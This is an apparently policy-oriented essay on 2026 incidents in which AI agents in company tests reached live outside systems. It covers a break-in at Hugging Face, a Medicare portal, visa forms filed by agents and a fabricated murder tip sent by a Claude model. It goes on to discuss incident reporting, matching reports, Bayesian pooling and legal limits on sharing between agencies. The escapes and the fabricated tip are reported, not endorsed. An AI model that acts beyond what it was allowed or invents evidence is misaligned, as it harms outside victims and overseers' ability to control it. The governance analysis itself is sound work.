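The same goes for a tip that another Claude model sent on 18 July to a website about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model made up a sighting near the crime scene, and a spam filter caught the message before any detective read it. The filter worked as it should, but it also removed the only sign the police had. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

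Anthropic found most of these cases in a review of test transcripts that began in July. The review started with hacking tests, in which the agents should have had no internet access, and only later covered tests in which they browsed real websites. Starting with the most dangerous tests made sense, but the agents filed 19 of the 20 visa forms after the review had begun, presumably in a kind of test it had not yet reached. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

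On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, as Axios noted.

European law may have played a part. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about agents that hijacked a German wiki, but would not say when it received the report, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether OpenAI met the reporting deadlines, which Fortune gives as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. If the report came in August, a European office knew that OpenAI's agents had interfered with an outside website other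 than Hugging Face while the Australian government still knew nothing about the interference with its own site.

### The dates side by side

| Case | Event | Company knew | First agency knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Early signs from 26 May; connection made on 20 July | By 21 July, from the announcement if not before | 16 July (break-in); 21 July (AI agents' role) |
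| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September (email sent); 11 September (email read) | 24 September |
| Visa applications | May and August | Some time after the review began in July | About 8 October | By 10 October |
| Philadelphia murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 10 October |
| Anthropic's breaches in hacking tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July, from the announcement if not before | 30 July |

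OpenAI went public about the Hugging Face break-in one day after making the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the portal. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had OpenAI's server name in its files, while Services Australia had noticed nothing. A company has more reason to hurry when the victim is about to work it out anyway, though two cases can't establish a rule, and the Services Australia incident was also much less serious.

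The next table sorts the delays by the four kinds of failure: to collect, share, understand and act. A company's silence counts as a failure to collect, even if the company knew everything.

| Delay | Length | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first sighting of the message board to the start of the intrusion | About 46 days | Collection for governments; understanding and action inside OpenAI |
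| Medicare: event to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 55 days | Collection |
| Medicare: internal record to email | At least 29 days | Collection |
| Medicare: email to the Signals Directorate | 5 days | Mostly understanding, since staff had to find the email and verify the flaw |
| Medicare: Signals Directorate to the AI Safety Institute | 4 days | Sharing |
| First visa form to notice | More than 4 months | Collection; the department had the form but could not have understood it |
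| Murder tip: event to discovery | 72 days | Collection |
| Murder tip: discovery to notice | 9 days | Collection |

The AI Safety Institute heard about the Medicare portal incident 93 days after it happened. The first 84 of those days passed before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. Perfect sharing within the government would therefore have saved at most nine days, and fewer if the security team needed time to check that the email was genuine.

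### What someone with all the files could have concluded

This reconstruction has the same hindsight problem as histories of Pearl Harbor, because warning signs are easier to pick out once the outcome is known. Information Age reports that OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Hacking tests also set off security alarms by design, so the staff on call on 27 June had an innocent explanation available. A fair reconstruction should therefore draw only conclusions that would have justified some modest precaution even if no intrusion had followed.

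One hypothetical official can read every agency's files and all public information. A second can also read the AI companies' internal records.

At the end of June, the first official has little to go on. The State Department has one unfinished visa form, and Services Australia may have some strange entries in its server logs, with no reference to AI in either. METR's Frontier Risk Report, made public in May, is the most useful item. The Decoder describes it as documenting dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The report could have justified a general worry about agents escaping their tests, but it gave no reason to look at a Medicare server.

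The second official could have concluded more. OpenAI had records of the message board, the forbidden internet access and the alarm of 27 June, and Anthropic had transcripts of break-ins going back to April. Together, these would have shown that agents at two companies were reaching live outside systems from tests meant to contain them. Neither company could have known this about the other's agents. About two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, this evidence would have justified asking every developer to check its test environments before running more hacking tests, but it would not have been enough to predict that Hugging Face was next.

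By the end of July, the first official has learned much of this without any secret material. OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced that their agents broke into real organisations, and METR is calling on companies to log such incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated. An official who put these announcements together could have asked whether other companies' agents had done the same, and whether any of the incidents involved government websites. Government websites had been involved at least twice, although it is possible that neither company knew this yet.

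At the end of August, the gap between the two officials is at its most damaging. OpenAI has had the Medicare case on file for more than two weeks, and the State Department has received 19 more forms. The first official has Meta's admission, OpenAI's long technical report on Hugging Face, and possibly the European Commission's report on the German wiki. From these, the first official could infer that more cases quite likely exist but could not identify the portal, which the second official could look up.

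The second premise holds, though in an unexpected form. The signs that agencies held were so ambiguous that nobody treated them as signs, and combining them with each other would have achieved almost nothing. But a visa form and a server log become informative when compared with a company's record of what its agent did that day. The incidents also give some support to the objection that some signs are alarming by themselves, because Hugging Face recognised a break-in without a partner, though it needed one to find out who was responsible.

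### Was collection or pooling the weak point?

The obvious objection to a joint assessment body is that agencies can't pool information they don't have. Most of the delay came from companies that had not noticed what their agents had done or had not told anyone, and a joint body would not have fixed that.

Both governments seem to have drawn this conclusion. In October Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the new Super Intelligence Force, called incident reporting by companies a central priority, according to MeriTalk. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it to reporters as mandatory reporting, which is a stronger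 commitment. The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders can't see how the review divided the blame between OpenAI and the government's own agencies. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had told Australia's parliament in October that notifying anyone was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it.

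A reporting duty would have helped less than these plans suggest. If it applied from the moment a company knew of an incident, it could have removed most of the 29 days that OpenAI took to send its email, but not the 55 days before that, when OpenAI did not yet know of anything to report. For the Philadelphia tip, it could have shortened only the last nine days, not the 72 before them. Shortening the earlier periods requires companies to search their own records sooner and in the right places.

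Supporters of pooling can reasonably reply that combined reports help agencies work out what to ask companies for. In the first week of August, a joint body could have read the announcements from OpenAI and Anthropic and asked every major developer for a list of government websites its test agents had accessed since April. OpenAI was about to finish writing up the Medicare case, so an early answer could have saved Australia several weeks. Anthropic might have turned to its web-browsing tests sooner, perhaps before its agents had filed all 19 of the August visa forms. Marles could have asked Altman the same question in person in early September.

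But two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, did ask a very similar question after the Hugging Face incident. They wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of other such cases. OpenAI refused to answer, according to a post by Ryan that Fortune cites. Ryan and Casar had no power to compel a reply, and a joint body without that power might do no better. In October the Super Intelligence Force declared that notification was "not optional" but named no penalty for staying silent, as PJ Media points out. Even the police might not ask. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation into the Medicare incident because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

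The August question poses another problem for supporters of pooling, because everything that prompted it was in the newspapers and nobody needed confidential reports to think of it. A single agency could have asked it, provided that someone there had the job of reading the separate announcements together and the authority to demand an answer. This is an argument for synthesis and legal powers, but only a weak one for moving files between agencies.

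Judging by the incidents of 2026, collecting reports was a much weaker point than pooling them. Pooling would have saved days inside the Australian government, and perhaps some weeks if the European Commission had the wiki report early and could have passed it on. It would have helped so little partly because there were few reports to pool. If mandatory reporting works, agencies will receive many more accounts of stray logins, strange forms and blocked requests. Most will be minor, and some will describe the same event from different sides, as OpenAI's and Hugging Face's files did in July.

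## How separate reports are matched and weighed together

Between late July and mid-September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each announced that their models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic went first, OpenAI and Meta followed within about a week, and Google came last, listing three companies' systems. All four had used the same testing firm, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all the breaches were part of a single issue in tests it ran in May. Anyone counting the announcements would have recorded that issue four times, and the problem would have appeared to be spreading. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, in which the test machines had live internet access but the models had been told they were in a simulation.

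It is hard to say how many warning signs that makes. Four companies' models acted on one fault at one supplier, and the announcements add up to roughly eight break-ins, but there may have been fewer victims. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that in OpenAI's case, the name of a made-up target happened to match a real domain. Two models given the same made-up target could therefore have attacked the same real website.

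Officials could just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat separate incidents as one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that same summer, but they got out through an unknown flaw in OpenAI's own test environment, and Irregular was not involved. An official who grouped all of that summer's break-ins under "Irregular" would have overlooked this more worrying case.

The third premise, that an analyst learns more from the signs together than from each one alone, depends on avoiding both mistakes. She first has to match the reports by working out which concern the same event, model or cause. Then she has to weigh them by deciding how much each one adds.

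### What the reports need to have in common

Two agencies can't match their reports of an event if only one of them would have recorded it. The US guidance of October 2026 should help by defining a control incident. According to National Law Review, the definition covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit controls. Four days after the guidance was published, an NSA (2026) press release about it described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent".

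These tests differ, and older schemes add more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news, calls an event an incident only if it causes actual harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database, an older public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The table applies all four wordings to two invented cases.

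| Wording | An agent tries a password nobody gave it, and the company blocks it | An agent obeys text hidden in a web page and leaks customer records |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance | Near-miss, or control incident if the attempt itself compromised a control | Not primarily a control incident, since the hidden text counts as an instruction |
| NSA press release | Not a control incident, since nothing happened in the real world | Control incident |
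| OECD | Hazard, if harm could plausibly have followed | Incident |
| AI Incident Database | Incident, as a near harm, if anyone publishes it | Incident |

The NSA presumably meant its press release only as a paraphrase, and the guidance itself should prevail. But a busy company lawyer may well read only the press release. Two companies that see similar events in a month could then send in quite different numbers of reports.

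Severity scales cause similar trouble. The OECD's scale runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. The US guidance also recommends severity scoring, but *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) found no standard method for rating AI incidents, so two agencies may rate the same incident differently. Severity ratings also mostly measure harm, and a blocked attempt causes none, so an agency that forwards only its serious cases will hold back many of its best warning signs.

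Even with shared definitions and scales, an analyst needs to know which model was involved and when. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposed form. It has 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, country, system name and version, and organisation behind the system are optional.

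That choice of mandatory criteria is nearly the opposite of what matching needs. Two reports about the same version of a model in the same ten minutes very probably concern one event, whereas two that share only a severity and type of harm may not. Perset and colleagues, though, wanted a form that anybody could fill in and that would help governments compare risks across countries, and they allow national authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven dimensions along which such systems differ and start with the policy goal, which seems right. A government that wants to connect reports should require the model and the date, and could do without the title.

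Each report also needs more than one date. The European Commission's form has separate entries for when an incident started, when it ended and when it was detected, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The break-ins at Irregular show why this helps. Anthropic's disclosure covered tests going back to April, while Constantin places the incidents in May. With one date per report, an analyst can't tell whether those are two events or one event dated in two ways. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* also suggests leaving facts that are hard to establish early, such as the number of people harmed, for a later submission. That works as long as both submissions carry the same reference number.

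Most of the facts needed to match reports are in company logs, and here the practices in the US guidance are more useful than its definition. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Under the guidance, companies should keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, and should check whether similar agents were involved. They should give the owners of compromised systems timelines and transcripts, even if the agent only used those systems to reach another target. Their voluntary reports to the NSA and CAISSI (formerly CAISI) should explain which system the agent got into, what it did without authorisation, and why.

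But the guidance is mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, so it covers only one side of a break-in. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security firm's co-founder points out that none of that year's outside victims was training or testing an agent when it was hit. The firm has a commercial interest in the complaint because it sells to potential victims, but the point matters for matching reports. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both kept records, which allowed them to discover that they were investigating the same incident.

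ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms. NIST plans to examine what AI incident reports need to contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. It is also considering separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for misuse or malfunction. Investigators often can't tell at first which kind of incident they have, so reports of both kinds would need the same basic fields.

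### Three reports, one record

In the hypothetical week that opened the first section, a regulator, a security service and a test institute each received one ambiguous report. The reports appear again below, with invented details and the record an analyst could make of them.

| Field | Regulator | Security service | Institute | Joint record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Agent tried a password nobody gave it | Large encrypted transfers to rented servers abroad | Model copied its own files in 3 of 10 sealed tests | All three, each under its own number |
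| Start | Thursday 20:05, California time | Friday 03:20, universal time | Tests in the following week | Friday 03:05 and 03:20, universal time; tests later |
| Holder learned of it | Monday | Wednesday | Friday | All three dates |
| Model | "Internal coder, build 7" | Unknown | "Preview 2" | Same model under two names, according to the company |
| Place | The company's rented machines | Hall 4 of a data centre | The institute's laboratory | The company rents hall 4 |
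| Holder's rating | Minor | None | Expected progress | Unconfirmed hazard |
| Origin of the information | Company log | Network records | The institute's own tests | Two events 15 minutes apart; possible common cause not yet checked |

No program would have matched "build 7" with "Preview 2", so someone had to phone the company. Someone also had to convert the times, because the reports dated the password attempt to Thursday and the transfers to Friday, though they were only fifteen minutes apart. The institute's finding concerns the same model and makes one explanation of the event more plausible, so it belongs in the record even though it isn't part of the event.

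The joint record links the three reports and leaves the originals intact. If it turns out that the company misread its lease and does rent hall 5, the analyst can remove the link without losing anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a similar design for public reports of agent failures. Each record gets a permanent number, like known software flaws in the CVE catalogue, and its classification is kept separate so that it can change. Unsupported fields stay marked as missing. This matters because someone who fills in a probable model name to complete the form may create a match that doesn't exist.

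### One entry point or many

Someone has to be able to see all three reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a single coordinator inside the US government. Companies, researchers and others would tell the coordinator about models with dangerous abilities, and the coordinator would pass the noteworthy reports to the agencies able to respond. O'Brien and colleagues meant this scheme as a minimum, so other channels would stay open.

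With a single entry point, a company doesn't have to decide whether it has a cyber incident or a control incident, and one team can check each new report against all the earlier ones. But that team also decides what counts as noteworthy, and none of the three reports in the hypothetical week would have qualified. Vague definitions make the job harder. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies may report too much and swamp the coordinator if they fear liability, or report too little if they are unsure of their legal protection.

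The United States currently has something closer to a system in which many offices receive reports and may exchange records. Each report goes to people who understand its subject, and one careless office can't hide it from everybody. However, ten offices form 45 pairs, and any pair that doesn't compare records can miss a match.

A mixture of the two is probably best. A company would file once and get one reference number, and every agency entitled to the report would receive a copy. Each holder would also enter a few facts about every report it received, from any source, in a shared index: times, model, network addresses and origin. The full reports would stay where they were until two entries matched. In the hypothetical week, the index would have brought the regulator and the security service together on Wednesday, provided that the officer had entered transfers he thought unimportant.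 (Whether the law and the rules on secrecy would let him is a separate problem.)

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The analyst uses the joint record to estimate how likely it is that the company has lost control of an agent. She starts at 2%, because about 2 in 100 suspicions of this kind have turned out to be real. This is higher than the one in a thousand used earlier because loss of control covers more cases than an agent escaping with a copy of itself.

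The calculation is easier in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a report like the regulator's turns up in 40% of cases where a company has lost control of an agent and in 10% of cases where it hasn't. The ratio is then 4. For the security service's report, the figures might be 25% and 5%, a ratio of 5, and for the institute's finding 60% and 20%, a ratio of 3. Only the ratio affects how much a report changes the probability of the hypothesis, so a report that is common when the hypothesis is true but equally common when it is false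 has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability the same.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Regulator's report alone | 4 | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Security service's report alone | 5 | 5 to 49 | 9.3% |
| Institute's finding alone | 3 | 3 to 49 | 5.8% |
| All three, if independent | 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 | 60 to 49 | 55% |

Counting cases shows why the ratios multiply. If 100 of 5,000 suspicions are real, a report like the regulator's would accompany 40 of the real ones and 490 of the 4,900 others. A report like the security service's would also accompany a quarter of those 40 and a twentieth of those 490, leaving 10 real cases and about 25 others. A finding like the institute's would leave 6 real cases and about 5 others, so slightly more than half of the remaining cases would be real.

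The third premise is strongest in this case. From its own report alone, each agency would put the probability of a loss of control below 10%, and could reasonably file the report and do nothing more. Anyone who had all three reports would think one more likely than not.

The 55% may be too high even if the reports are independent, because the analyst has gathered only the alarming ones, and other agencies may have looked and seen nothing. Suppose three more agencies looked, and each would have noticed something in 30% of real cases and never in innocent ones. If all three saw nothing, each agency's silence has a ratio of 0.7, and together the three lower the 55% to about 30%. A joint body that collects alarms without asking who saw nothing will therefore tend to overestimate the danger.

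### Counting one event twice

The multiplication in the last row of the table is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that knowing one report must not make another more or less likely, both when the hypothesis is assumed true and when it is assumed false.

Suppose she learns that the password in Monday's report belongs to the program that made the transfers. The company blocked the first attempt but missed another a few minutes later, so the regulator's report and the security service's report come from the same event. The password alarm would have gone off whether a runaway agent started the transfers or an engineer did, using the agent's session to make a backup. Once she knows about the transfers, the alarm therefore adds no evidence, and its ratio falls from 4 to 1. If she keeps the 5 for the transfers and the 3 for the institute's finding, the odds are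 15 to 49, a probability of about 23%.

The probability has dropped by more than half, to 23%, even though none of the reports has changed or contained an error. A minister would surely want to know which of the two figures was right. If the reports only partly overlap, the probability falls between the two. For example, it would be 38% if the alarm still had a ratio of 2 given the transfers.

The analyst therefore needs to know where each report came from. Otherwise, a rumour that reaches the joint body through three agencies will look like three confirmations. A label such as "security service, reliable" isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the service saw the transfers itself or heard about them from someone who had also told the regulator. A service that won't name its source could still attach a code to it, so that two reports from the same source carry the same code.

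Whether reports overlap also depends on the question. Constantin sensibly concludes that the Irregular case, which involved one misconfigured test environment, is evidence about a supplier's management, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of four models would have been evidence about the models' abilities. The four announcements count only once as evidence that testing firms in general are careless. But for the question of what models do when they are told they are in a simulation and the internet is left connected, they are much closer to four observations, because each company's model attacked a real system. An analyst who kept only one merged entry could no longer answer that question.

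### Why most alarms will be false

An analyst at a joint body would receive far more than three reports, so she would need a screen, which is a rule or program that picks out the ones worth a person's time. Suppose the agencies hold 1,000 suspicions, of which 20 (again 2%) are real, and the screen catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

The screen flags 18 of the 20 real cases and 49 of the 980 innocent ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real, even though the screen sorts roughly 95% of all suspicions correctly. Innocent cases are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the real cases do. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 18 (the 90% of real cases flagged divided by the 5% of innocent ones), so it raises the odds that a case is real from 1:49 to 18:49.

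The starting rate can be much lower than 2%. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests and found three in which a model had reached a real system. That is about one run in 47,000. At that rate, the same screen would wrongly flag around 7,000 runs while catching two or three real cases.

A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If it is as good as the first and independent of it, about 16 real cases and two or three false alarms remain, but four of the original 20 real cases are missed. If the second agency runs the same software on the same logs, it will flag the same 49 innocent cases again, and they will look confirmed.

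By this arithmetic, pooling makes the screen less useful if it only adds more suspicions. Suppose a new reporting duty brings in another 9,000 suspicions, all innocent. The screen now produces 517 alarms, of which 18, or about 3%, are real, and few officials would read them all carefully. Pooling can help because matched records allow a better screen. If the shared index showed that most of the suspicious transfers were scheduled backups, and this cut the share of innocent cases flagged from 5% to 1%, the original 1,000 suspicions would produce about 28 alarms, of which 18 would be real.

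### When the count rises and the danger doesn't

Suppose AI companies have 40 control incidents every year and report a quarter of them, so the government counts 10. If a new reporting duty then raises the share to three quarters, the government counts 30. A chart of these reports would show incidents tripling even though the models had not changed.

Publicity can do the same. In the Irregular case, the public count rose in late July, twice in August and again in September, although the incidents had all taken place months earlier, in the spring. Sorting them by date of disclosure instead of date of event makes them look like a worsening trend. Databases compiled from the news have the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* finds that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database probably draw on largely overlapping sources and depend on what the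 press can see, so a rise in both is weak evidence of a real increase. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that such databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered.

How hard people look for incidents matters at least as much. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 cases that the four companies disclosed between July and October 2026, but its author's own tally is over 80. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, mostly from internal safety tests and with no known harm. Around the same time, OpenAI began reporting cases in which its models had acted against human intentions. These figures could all be accurate because they count different things.

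Different figures for a single test can also mislead. In July, UK AISI ran advanced agents through a hacking exercise 122 times. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system* reports 19 unauthorised actions online. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* adds that those actions came from only 10 runs. That is 8% of runs, but a reader who saw only the first figure might divide 19 by 122 and get 16%. The institute allowed internet access and switched off some of the safeguards, so neither figure is a failure rate for products on sale.

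A joint body could avoid most of this by sorting cases by the date of the event and dividing the number of cases by the number of test runs that companies had searched. It could also ask UK AISI or CAISSI to repeat the exercise every few months, because a rise from 10 runs in 122 to 30 in 122 would be hard to attribute to press coverage. A reporting duty makes it harder to compare counts with the previous year's, but it helps analysts interpret a company's silence. If companies report three quarters of their incidents instead of one quarter, silence is much better evidence that nothing happened.

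### Averaging the experts

Sometimes the analyst has no likelihood ratios, only a probability from each expert. Analysts usually average these probabilities in one of two common ways. A linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities, with more weight for some experts if that seems justified. For a yes-or-no question, a logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. With three equally weighted experts, this means multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root.

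Either method can go badly wrong if the experts have different evidence. In the worked example, the three agencies would report 7.5%, 9.3% and 5.8%. The linear pool gives 7.5% and the logarithmic pool 7.4%, but the correct answer, if the reports are independent, is 55%. An average can't be higher than the highest report, so a committee that averages the agencies' numbers loses the main benefit of pooling, which is that three weak signs may add up to a strong one. To combine separate evidence, the analyst has to work out each agency's likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios together, counting the shared starting point of 2% only once.

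Averaging makes more sense when experts have all read the same file and still disagree. Suppose three experts say 1%, 10% and 60%. The linear pool gives 24% and the logarithmic pool about 11%. The linear pool depends mostly on the highest estimate. If the first expert lowered her estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the linear pool would hardly change, but the logarithmic pool would fall to about 2.5%. That sensitivity is an advantage if she has found proof that the transfers were backups, but a serious fault if she is merely overconfident. A single estimate of zero also makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other experts think.

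The linear pool's result also depends on whether the committee averages the experts' estimates before or after updating them on new evidence. Suppose a further report arrives with a likelihood ratio of 5, and everyone agrees on that figure. If the committee averages first and then applies the new report, the linear pool gives 61%. If each expert applies the report first and the committee then averages, it gives 43%. The logarithmic pool gives 37% either way. It would be awkward if a government's estimate depended on whether the committee met before or after a report arrived, so this is a good reason to prefer the logarithmic pool, provided that someone asks the experts with extreme numbers to explain them.

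### The ratios are guesses

A sceptic will object that nobody knows these likelihood ratios. No government has records of a hundred companies that lost control of an AI agent, so an analyst can't count how many of them had a password alarm go off first. The 4, 5 and 3 are somebody's impressions, and so is the figure produced by multiplying them, although it looks like a measurement.

This objection is mostly right, and the example's result is more sensitive to its inputs than the table suggests. If each ratio is half as large, the probability is 13% instead of 55%. If each is twice as large, it is 91%. With a starting probability of 0.5% instead of 2%, the original ratios give 23%. An honest analyst would report a range, which in this case would be very wide. An agency that knows its ratio will be multiplied with others may also be tempted to inflate it to get more attention.

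An analyst who refuses to state ratios still has to decide how much each report matters, and her wording will hide the guess. Two officials might both call the transfers "concerning" without noticing that they disagree. If one has to write down a ratio of 5 and the other 1.2, they will see the disagreement and can find out the reason for it. One of them may have worked with data centres, for example, and think such transfers are routine.

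Agencies can often check that half of the ratio. Although nobody can count the transfers that runaway agents make, the security service can count how often this data centre sends large encrypted transfers abroad on an ordinary Friday. If it does so every week, the ratio cannot be 5, because a sign that appears every week anyway cannot be five times as likely when an agent has escaped.

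## What stops agencies from sharing

In the hypothetical week, a shared index would have brought the regulator and the security service together on Wednesday if both had made an entry. Either could have had a decent reason not to. The security service may have learned of the transfers from a network operator that secretly helps it, and the regulator may have promised the AI company to keep its report confidential. The fourth premise, that governments can combine the signs without unacceptable legal, security or organisational problems, depends on whether agencies can get around such obstacles while still protecting what they exist to protect, such as secret sources and confidential reports.

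### Classified information

Governments classify intelligence largely to protect the way they got it. If engineers at a foreign AI laboratory found out that the NSA was reading their messages, they would change how they communicate and the NSA would lose the source. Officials can therefore read such material only if they have a security clearance and need the information for a specific part of their work. Most people at a consumer protection agency or a state emergency office don't have a clearance, so they can't see intelligence that might explain their own reports.

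The agency that produced a report can also control who sees it next. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), a US agency may pass a classified report to other cleared readers unless the originating agency has marked it as needing permission. Agencies use this marking because they may know that a harmless-looking sentence would identify the source. The marking especially hampers joint assessment bodies, which work mostly with other agencies' information. If an assessment draws on six reports and two carry the marking, the body needs two permissions for each new reader and must rewrite the assessment if either is refused.

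The same order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately. Agencies combine warning signs largely to find such things, so three unclassified reports like those in the hypothetical week could produce a secret assessment. The regulator who supplied the first report might not have the clearance to read the assessment.

One remedy is to share an unclassified extract. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that on 22 June 2026 the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI models capable of serious hacking were only months from being widely available. So intelligence services can publish a common judgment when they want to, but nobody could match that warning with anything because it concerned a general trend. An extract for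 a shared index would need to give a time and a network address, with no judgment and no hint of the source. Someone who knows the source well has to write it, and that person is usually busy.

Agencies can also lend each other cleared staff. A regulator's engineer with a desk at the security service could read both sets of files and notice that the company rents the data centre. However, she would need permission to tell her own office what she had read, and clearances can take months. The regulator would also lose an engineer, and it probably has few.

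A more limited remedy is a query that returns only a yes or a no. The regulator enters a network address, a computer at the security service checks it against the service's records, and a yes leads to a phone call between two cleared officials. Neither side opens its files. But the computer finds only exact matches. In the hypothetical week, either the two names for one model or the two time zones would have produced a no. A false no may be worse than getting no answer, because the regulator would take it as reassurance.

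Each yes also reveals an address that interests the service, so anyone with unlimited queries could build a list of them by entering one address after another. Scrambling the addresses before comparing them is not enough by itself, because the older type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values and a computer can try them all. The service would have to limit the number of queries and record who makes them.

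### Trade secrets, personal data and criminal files

Most of what a regulator learns about an AI company is unclassified but still protected. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime and can lose their job. Companies would hand over much less without such a rule. But the rule also means that when another agency requests an incident log, the official who holds it will consult a lawyer before considering whether the log is important.

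Sharing also raises privacy concerns, because an AI company's logs contain what people typed to a chatbot, which may include their illnesses, debts and opinions of the government. European data protection law restricts the use of personal data for purposes incompatible with the one they were collected for, and American privacy law has a weaker version of this rule. Without such limits, a security service that couldn't get a warrant for someone's conversations could get them from a safety regulator that had collected them. But the limits may also prevent agencies from sharing the transcripts that would best explain an incident.

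Criminal investigators keep their files confidential to protect suspects who may be innocent and to avoid alerting guilty ones. If prosecutors used a grand jury to trace the intruder at the hypothetical Ohio bank, federal rules would restrict what they could pass on. After 2001, Congress made it easier for the FBI and the CIA to share information and widened the grand jury exceptions for foreign intelligence. But those exceptions may well not cover a runaway AI agent from a California company.

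The usual remedy is a legal gateway, and the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom each have one that matters for AI.

| Provision | What it permits | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US: Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (6 U.S.C. 1501–10) | Companies may share signs of cyber threats with each other and with the government | Covers only cyber threats and defences against them; agencies may use the information mainly for cybersecurity |
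| EU: AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission and national authorities may exchange information and issue warnings | They must protect trade secrets, public security and legal proceedings; they may share confidential material with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement |
| UK: Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, section 19 | Anyone may give an intelligence service information that helps it do its job, even information received in confidence | Data protection law still applies; the services may pass information out only for listed purposes |

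Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality, but under its fourth paragraph that duty doesn't affect the exchange of information between authorities or the spreading of warnings. A cautious official could still easily read the article as a ban on sharing. The rules are stricter for countries outside the EU. Even if OpenAI's report about the German wiki had led a Commission official to consider warning Australia, the Commission could have passed on confidential details only if it had a suitable arrangement with the country.

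The British provision lets UK AISI give GCHQ almost anything relevant, but GCHQ can pass information back only for its own functions or for criminal proceedings. Those functions include advice on cybersecurity, so GCHQ may be able to share warning signs about hacking. It is less clear that it could share a sign that a model deceives its trainers. If governments pool warning signs through legal gateways like this one, the signs will collect in the most secretive agencies, where the fewest AI engineers can see them.

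A wider gateway would let through unexpected signs, but it would also remove much of the protection of purpose limits. If lawmakers list the kinds of information that may pass, they will leave out whatever they didn't think of. Nobody drafting such a list in 2025 would have included unfinished visa applications. A reasonable compromise is to list the few facts that the shared index needs and allow those to pass for any AI warning. The agency holding the file would then decide case by case whether to share the rest.

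### What a test institute has promised

UK AISI and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements that are largely unpublished, so outsiders can only infer their likely terms. A company that gives an institute access to an unreleased model will want it to use that access only for testing, keep technical details confidential, and perhaps show the company any findings first. These terms are ordinary for valuable property, and without them the company might not provide the model at all.

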